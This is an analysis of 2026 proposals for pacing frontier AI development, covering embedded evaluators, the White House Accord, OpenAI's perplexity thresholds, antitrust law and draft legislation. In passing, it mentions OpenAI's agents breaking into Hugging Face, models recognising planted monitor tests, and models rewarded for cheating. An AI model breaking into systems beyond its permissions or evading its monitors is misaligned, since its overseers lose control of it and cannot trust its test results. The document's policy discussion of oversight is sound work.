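If companies want to hold each other to a slowdown, their agreement has to settle whom it binds, what it limits, what triggers the limit, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks it. Developers and their employees made several proposals between July and November 2026, and the leaders of six technology companies also agreed to one from the White House. The proposals that would slow AI the most do not settle most of these terms.

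| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, 28 July | Nobody | Nothing yet | Open | Open | Nothing |
| Amodei's first step, 12 September: embedded evaluators | Anthropic and, since Altman's pledge, OpenAI | What a company can hide | Nothing; the duty is continuous | Outside evaluators such as METR | Bad publicity |
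| Amodei's second step: coordination among democracies | Frontier developers in democratic countries | The rate of "unchecked" AI progress | For the companies to agree | Embedded evaluators | Open |
| Amodei's third step: global coordination | Governments, including China's | From AI-assisted bioweapons up to all AI development | For governments to agree | Open | Open |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies | How the companies supervise themselves | Nothing; the duties are continuous | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
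| Pachocki's essay, 22 November | Developers that join | How well models predict text, alongside other measurements | A score that nobody has chosen yet | Open | Open |
| OpenAI's statement, 30 November | Every frontier developer, if all agree | How far AI exceeds human intelligence | A series of thresholds, with no first one yet | Open | Open |

### A request for tools

The employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out about a week after OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, as well as Amodei and Pachocki. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier. They asked only that the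 US government back international work on the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter didn't ask any company to slow down, which helps explain why so many people from rival companies signed it. But its request makes sense, because a developer that would slow down if its rivals did needs good evidence that they are doing so, and it currently has very little.

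In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, tried to turn the request into a programme. They wanted the government to speed up work on verification technology that would allow agreements between parties that distrust each other. They also defined "pacing" more precisely. Someone would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, companies would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers weren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they thought it would be impossible without preparation now.

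### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei explained why he wanted a slowdown after seeing little point in one in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

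Amodei's first step is for each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its models and processes. Anthropic committed to this alone. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Parts of this would need government help, including an exemption from competition law. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" without waiting for legislation, and that embedded evaluators would make this easier.

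The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels of such coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei compared this limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it was right at the edge of what was possible.

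Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon expressed support, as Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access, but Musk's three-word reply committed xAI to nothing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan.

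The second step depends on the US government's help, but the government was less keen. The New Indian Express reported that within three days of the essay, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, giving it the widest corporate membership of any of these arrangements. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as a four-layer framework for oversight that relies on the industry to regulate itself. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

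According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei wrote in November that it also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. If so, Meta and xAI have at least signed a document that supports the idea.

These arrangements provide for supervision, so an auditor could find that a company had followed all its internal controls while its models improved as fast as ever. The accord could still help with a later slowdown, because companies that already had auditors in place would find it easier to show that they were keeping to a limit. Altman has tried to use it that way. He said that the labs had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that discussing a shared measure of AI progress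 would help them do that.

### OpenAI's moving limits

The measure Altman had in mind came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he proposed that developers commit to staying within certain limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

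Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this a company position. OpenAI now proposes limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits would move as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. They would apply even if alignment succeeded, because OpenAI thinks a perfectly aligned system might be too far beyond human understanding for anyone to control.

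OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The developer would bear the burden of proof and couldn't go past the limit until monitoring had improved. If alignment and monitoring proved very hard, the limit would stay in place, which makes this the closest of all the proposals to a plan for that case.

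The statement is also badly incomplete. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Diario TI added that it gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei's proposals for legislation, published hours earlier, would have the law decide.

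The milestone is as vague as the limit. One developer might call its monitor good enough because it caught 95% of the misbehaviour that researchers had planted, while a rival demanded 99.9%. Either figure could be meaningless if the model recognised the planted cases. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will "require some degree of judgment", but if each company judges for itself, the one with the lowest standards will proceed first.

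### How perplexity works

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the tokens that really did come next. If there are N of these, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

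and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower scores are better. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. The log-perplexity is ln 64 / 4, or about 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

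Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%. So an agreement would have to hold companies to differences of a few percentage points in this probability.

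There may be little time to set the first limit. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Pachocki says that progress sped up sharply in 2026. He thinks AI could produce a great many advances in quick succession in this stage of training as soon as 2027.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. But they can track perplexity while a model is still training, so they could see a perplexity limit approaching and stop in time. A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a limit on computing power. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus argued that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on computing would miss.

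### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Mint's *Explained* points out that perplexity scores are comparable only if the models read the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Suppose a second company's software splits the text in the example into three tokens instead of four. Its model gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64, so it predicts the text equally well. But its log-perplexity is ln 64 / 3, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. The second company could claim to be further from a limit even though the two models were equally good.

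A fairly simple solution to this problem is to report bits per byte, which is the model's total uncertainty about a text divided by the text's length in bytes. The result doesn't depend on how each model splits the text. If the text in the example is 12 bytes long, both models score (log₂ 64) / 12, or 0.5 bits per byte. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who suggested that companies might need to report this measure.

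Choosing the text to test models on is harder. OpenAI's models may be unusually good at predicting OpenAI's code because they have learned from similar code. Diario TI noted that outsiders can't check scores from a private codebase. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on the same text, and it scored 0.819, roughly level with the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were comparable because Microsoft splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. Suleyman called the access a special case.

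If companies made the test text public, developers could train on it to raise their models' scores. Under an agreement to slow down, a company close to the limit might instead leave anything resembling the test out of its training data, so that its model looked weaker than it was.

Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it misses much of what makes models capable. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built nearly everything it released in those years, including its reasoning models. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, though it would have to get its rivals to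 agree on those too.

The number is still useful, and Mowshowitz thinks trends within one company's models would be informative even before anyone can compare companies. He called on Anthropic to publish its own scores. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, but he complained that it hadn't named a concrete alternative. He also accepted that securities law might prevent the company from publishing before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

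### What embedded evaluators can see

Trusted outside evaluators embedded in each company could solve part of this problem. They could keep a text secret, run each company's models on it and publish the results in bits per byte, so no company would have to give its models or test data to a rival. They could also check that each company had given them its newest model.

Amodei described a broader role for evaluators, who would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. An evaluator who can see the training process might discover, for example, that the company had rewarded the model for cheating, which a test of the finished model could miss.

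According to Infobae, Amodei proposed giving evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic and the evaluators could disagree about what to remove, since an unfavourable finding might also contain trade secrets.

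Evaluators with this access could check some things that outsiders now have to take on trust, for example when Anthropic had planned to begin training its next model and when it really began. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research would be harder to check. Tech Trenches objected that the exemption for safety work depends on a line between safety and capabilities research that Anthropic draws for itself. An evaluator could see what the model was working on but might still disagree with Anthropic about whether that work counted as safety research.

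Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison makes the idea seem less strange, because banks also have secrets and competitors. But a bank supervisor represents a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR is a nonprofit that works inside Anthropic with the company's permission. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic would decide what to do about it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the November proposals for legislation would make embedded evaluators compulsory. That would at least stop a company from removing them.

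### Have the companies kept their promise?

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, who had called the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent, wrote that the labs were doing good by letting evaluators in but were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised. He thought this was because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying.

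A company's wish to protect its trade secrets is understandable, but it creates a serious problem. Those secrets are likely to include its methods for training better models faster, which an evaluator would need to understand to check a limit on recursive self-improvement. An evaluator without access to them may be able to investigate an incident but not verify a slowdown.

Even partial access is useful. METR could calculate the 1.97 figure for acceleration at Anthropic only because it had the private version of the company's Risk Report. Readers of the public version could not tell how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

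Evaluators also need continuing access, which is supposed to let them verify a developer's repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research still hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs to its internal systems.

### What nobody could check abroad

Evaluators embedded at companies in San Francisco can't see what a laboratory in China is doing. The Chinese government would have to let evaluators into laboratories there too, and would probably want similar access to American companies in return.

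The New Indian Express argued that Amodei's comparison with SALT breaks down over verification, because outsiders can't measure an AI's rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering routine questions. The newspaper preferred the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. An AI treaty on the same principle would cover only what each side could observe. Amodei conceded that countries might be able to game limits on the inputs to AI.

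One partial check is to measure how well Chinese models predict text. Outsiders can do this because Chinese developers release many models that anyone can download. The results would show roughly what China had been able to build some months earlier, but nothing about models that developers kept private.

Better verification helps only if both countries want to slow down. The New Indian Express cited a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, which they call "Trust", both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. This is like the assurance game in the previous section, and verification could solve it. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to catch up, so verification would only confirm that the laggard was racing.

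The newspaper thought Amodei's essay assumed the second case, since he wants to slow American development while using export controls to hold China back. In the researchers' model, Subversion ends when the laggard fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If that is right, showing Chinese officials evidence of dangerous AI behaviour could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls, though Amodei's essay gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on incidents. Export controls might also make China less willing to listen. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance.

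Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, with the next due by November. Amodei welcomed this. An incident channel doesn't limit anything or let either government inspect the other, but it could be used to share evidence that might change a government's mind. Altman asked for more in September, telling the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin noted.

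### Which proposals bind anyone today?

As of the start of December 2026, no agreement obliges any developer to slow down. The firmest commitments to come out of these proposals are the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit evaluators, which neither company made conditional on a law. These pledges require the companies to let evaluators observe them, so Anthropic could speed up without breaking its pledge.

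The six signatories of the White House Accord have accepted obligations about how they supervise themselves, but only public opinion and the president's displeasure can enforce them. OpenAI's proposed limits can't yet bind even OpenAI, because it hasn't said where the first limit is. OpenAI also wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. That sounds like a unilateral commitment, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a system put that control at risk.

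Anthropic keeps its proposals separate from its plans. According to Mowshowitz, it tells investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic also disclosed there that it had recently delayed a training run, but it chose to do so on its own, and no rival has agreed to do the same.

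## Would competition law allow rivals to slow down together?

Even if developers agreed on a limit and a way to check it, their agreement might be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown is such an agreement. Amodei recognized this problem in September and suggested that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Six days after his essay appeared, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI), accusing them of agreeing to slow down.

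### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans any agreement between companies that restrains trade. Read literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices or restrict output.

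A joint pause looks a lot like a restriction of output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Felstead (2026) described it as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it that way, the developers would lose no matter how good their safety reasons were.

Rivals that agreed to slow down might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The Supreme Court did so in a 1984 case about televised college football because sports teams have to agree on some rules to have anything to sell, though the college association still lost. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts may also hesitate to condemn a type of arrangement they have little experience with.

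Courts may not give safety much weight under the rule of reason either. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers who say that the AI race is too dangerous would be making a similar argument, though a court might be more sympathetic if the race threatened catastrophe for people who had never bought the product.

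Specialists disagree about how a court would decide. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint work on safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, likewise says a court would see a promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down collectively.

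This is sensible legal advice, but it would be little use if alignment proves hard. If every company sets its own timetable, none can rely on the others to wait. As Felstead pointed out, the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

### Three agreements of increasing risk

Anthropic would run little antitrust risk by telling OpenAI and Google about a new way of stealing models if the companies shared only technical details. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk would rise if the companies also exchanged prices or release dates, which rivals can use to coordinate. Semafor's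 *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cited an April report that the three companies were already working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

If the companies adopted a common test for dangerous hacking abilities, their collaboration might fall under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to many joint research projects and to the work of standards organisations. Felstead thought that designing and running safety tests together would probably qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's public models in 2025.

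A common standard could still raise competition problems if it kept smaller companies out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected that the leading developers would get to define the safety rules for everyone (Jordan Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). AI developers would also run a risk if they agreed not to go beyond the common test. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for a similar agreement, in which they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

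A promise not to train models above a set capability for six months is the legally riskiest of the three agreements. It directly limits what rivals may develop, and the 1993 law probably wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. Felstead suggested amending the law to allow pauses that are time-limited, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

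The legal risk also depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead compared four versions proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the first, each developer decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure, so there is no agreement and little legal risk. In the second, the developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a test, and the risk is considerable. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure would still hold back another company's products. In the fourth, the law requires the pause, which removes the antitrust problem.

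By the same reasoning, it could be illegal for OpenAI to keep its 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. OpenAI can stop competing without the rival's agreement, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the help.

European law has a similar ban, with an exception for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefits. Such agreements must also not eliminate competition, and a pause by every leading developer might not meet that condition.

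### Anthropic's offer to pause if others did

Felstead was responding to an offer in *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It added that if systems existed that let developers verify each other's restraint, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

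Anthropic was saying only what it expected to do once a means of verification existed, although the quote on its own sounds like a promise to join any general pause. The essay added that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and to know in advance what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Developers have not yet met these conditions.

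Making such an offer is probably legal, but accepting it might create the kind of agreement that section 1 forbids. The September lawsuit uses this logic, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A more precise offer, such as a promise to extend a pause for as long as named rivals held back, would be more useful to those rivals but also easier to portray as a contract.

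### What the lawsuit could do

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want damages, which antitrust law triples. According to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), they also want a court order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons.

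The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The case looks weak on these facts because the defendants had agreed in public that the industry should slow down, but by December none had publicly accepted a joint limit on its models. The private talks could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. Still, the lawsuit shows how quickly somebody would sue over a real pause.

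Damages alone might not deter a company that was seriously worried about alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million subscribers pay $20 a month and a six-month pause makes the service worth 10% less to them. They lose $120 million, or $360 million when tripled, which is far less than the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. But Felstead also warned of years of litigation, follow-on lawsuits and claims by state attorneys general, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A court order could also end the agreement. It probably wouldn't force anyone to resume training, but each company would again have to worry that its rivals were about to.

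### How developers could get permission

In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic said that regulators should explain what safety coordination existing antitrust law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began asking for public comment on a replacement in February 2026 and later extended the deadline to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). Even helpful guidance would not stop customers or states from suing, and a later administration could change it.

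A developer could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department can answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A favourable answer would describe only the department's present intentions, but it would still be useful. Felstead wrote in November 2025 that frontier developers had apparently not tried this, perhaps because they feared getting no clear answer and attracting an investigation.

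Congress could give stronger protection. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill with a companion in the House. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. But the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would protect agreements to delay or limit the training and release of AI, as well as the sharing of threat information. The risks it covers include AI that people can no longer control, and AI that improves itself in ways likely to lead to such a loss of control. A six-month limit on training could therefore qualify.

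The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They wouldn't need its approval, but if somebody sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. A company that also hoped to save money or protect its lead might fail that test. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the overall risk, perhaps by letting a less careful developer catch up. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders might not learn what the companies had agreed to.

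The bill would not make any company pause, and it hasn't become law. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy listed no further action by late August. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reported on 2 December that there were still no new laws.

Felstead considers a legal mandate the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. A mandate would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement. Amodei reached the same conclusion in November, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

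### A real obstacle or an excuse?

Some critics think the developers are using antitrust law as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. Former antitrust enforcers Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also see no need for an exemption. Kanter said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

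Kanter's argument works well for sharing tests and information about threats, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree to stop training. Mondaq noted that the 2014 statement on cyber threats doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of AI development. The legal risk of a binding pause seems real to me, and *Buist* suggests that the companies would soon be sued. Felstead takes this risk seriously but still opposes a general exemption, because companies could use one as cover for ordinary collusion.

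AI companies could have done more to find out whether competition law allows them to slow down together. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But there is no public sign that any of them has asked the Justice Department to review a particular pause, although Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

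The developers can reasonably reply that they can't submit a plan for review until they have one, but then antitrust law isn't yet what is stopping them. They could draft a six-month limit, specifying what would trigger it and who would inspect for compliance, and ask the department whether it would sue. Each developer could also pause alone without permission.

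## What laws are developers asking for, and could they arrive in time?

A law could make every frontier developer in a country slow down at the same time, without an agreement between them that a court might treat as a conspiracy. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for binding federal rules in 2026. Anthropic's requests became much more demanding over the year, and by December it was asking for the government to have the power to stop a company from training a model. That power would be very useful if alignment proved hard, but none of the main AI laws grants it.

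### From disclosure to blocking a release

In June 2025, Amodei was mainly asking for disclosure. President Trump's budget bill at the time included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Amodei called "far too blunt". Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reported that he instead wanted a national framework requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies and their efforts to reduce risk.

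A year later, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. He wrote that when a list of requirements is rigid, the ones that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of the effort. Then Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. Amodei thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI not long after.

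He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations would run the tests. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

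The comparison with aviation works less well if alignment is hard. Inspecting an airliner before it carries passengers makes sense because it is fairly harmless until it flies. But an AI model can do harm before it is deployed, inside the company that built it, where it may already be writing code and running experiments. The June proposal gave the government power over deployment but did not mention stopping a training run.

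Aviation regulators have also learned much from crashes. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get to write better rules afterwards. Amodei conceded that the most powerful systems might become more like nuclear material than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules. In June he didn't want to get ahead of the evidence, but within six months he went considerably further.

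### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei listed five elements he thought any effective AI safety law should have. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan, summarises them.

Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, not just before releasing it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly but could give sensitive material to regulators or independent evaluators in private. Mowshowitz supported this but doubted that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming its reports. He pointed out that Anthropic had already written one framework to comply with California's law and kept its real policy separate.

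Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would then examine the models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. They would also try to break the protections around the company's weights and secret methods. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could follow a defined procedure to block internal use and training as well as commercial release. The power to block internal use and training is the main advance on the June proposal, because it would let a regulator act while a dangerous model was still inside the company.

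The third element is compulsory embedded evaluators, who could come directly from the government.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using it to improve future models. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work.

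Finally, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs to exceed each one. Hot Air reports that Amodei suggested the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, for this role. The agency could block the training or use of any model that lacked the safeguards required for its capabilities, even if nobody had shown that the model posed an imminent danger. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power.

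This last rule matters most if alignment proves hard, because the government wouldn't have to prove that a model was dangerous before stopping it. If the agency required developers to show that models above some threshold had no dangerous goals, and nobody could, development would stop at that threshold until somebody did. Amodei rejects a pause, but a strict version of his rule could produce one that lasted for years. The agency would determine how strict the rule is, because his outline lets it set the thresholds and safeguards.

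The law would also have to define which companies it covered. Amodei says the rules should fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. Hot Air published the objection that Anthropic's draft legislation set the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, only 1% of the roughly 10²⁷ now used to train frontier models. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Raising the threshold would spare smaller companies but could exclude a dangerous model if developers learn to train more efficiently.

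### How much would a waiting period slow AI down?

Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod is a good one, because a fixed wait has little effect on slow development but a large effect on fast development.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model, using the previous one to help. It produces about three models a year. If it waits 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, each cycle takes 210 days and the company produces about 1.7 models a year, a slowdown of 43%. Now suppose AI has automated nearly all of the work, so that building each model takes only ten days. Without the wait, the company would produce more than 36 models a year. With it, each cycle would take 100 days and the company would produce fewer than four, a slowdown of 90%.

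A 90-day wait would limit AI development to about four generations a year, no matter how quickly AI could do the research. A 60-day wait would allow up to about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself would allow up to 26.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even the longer waits are too short. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The example supports his view, because the fully automated company still produces slightly more generations a year under the 90-day rule than it did before automation, when there was no rule. Each generation might also be a larger step than before, and a waiting period doesn't limit that.

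The rule applies only to models that are "significantly" more capable, so a company might train ten models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none of them had to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. But the power to extend the wait is the more important part of the proposal if alignment takes years to solve.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

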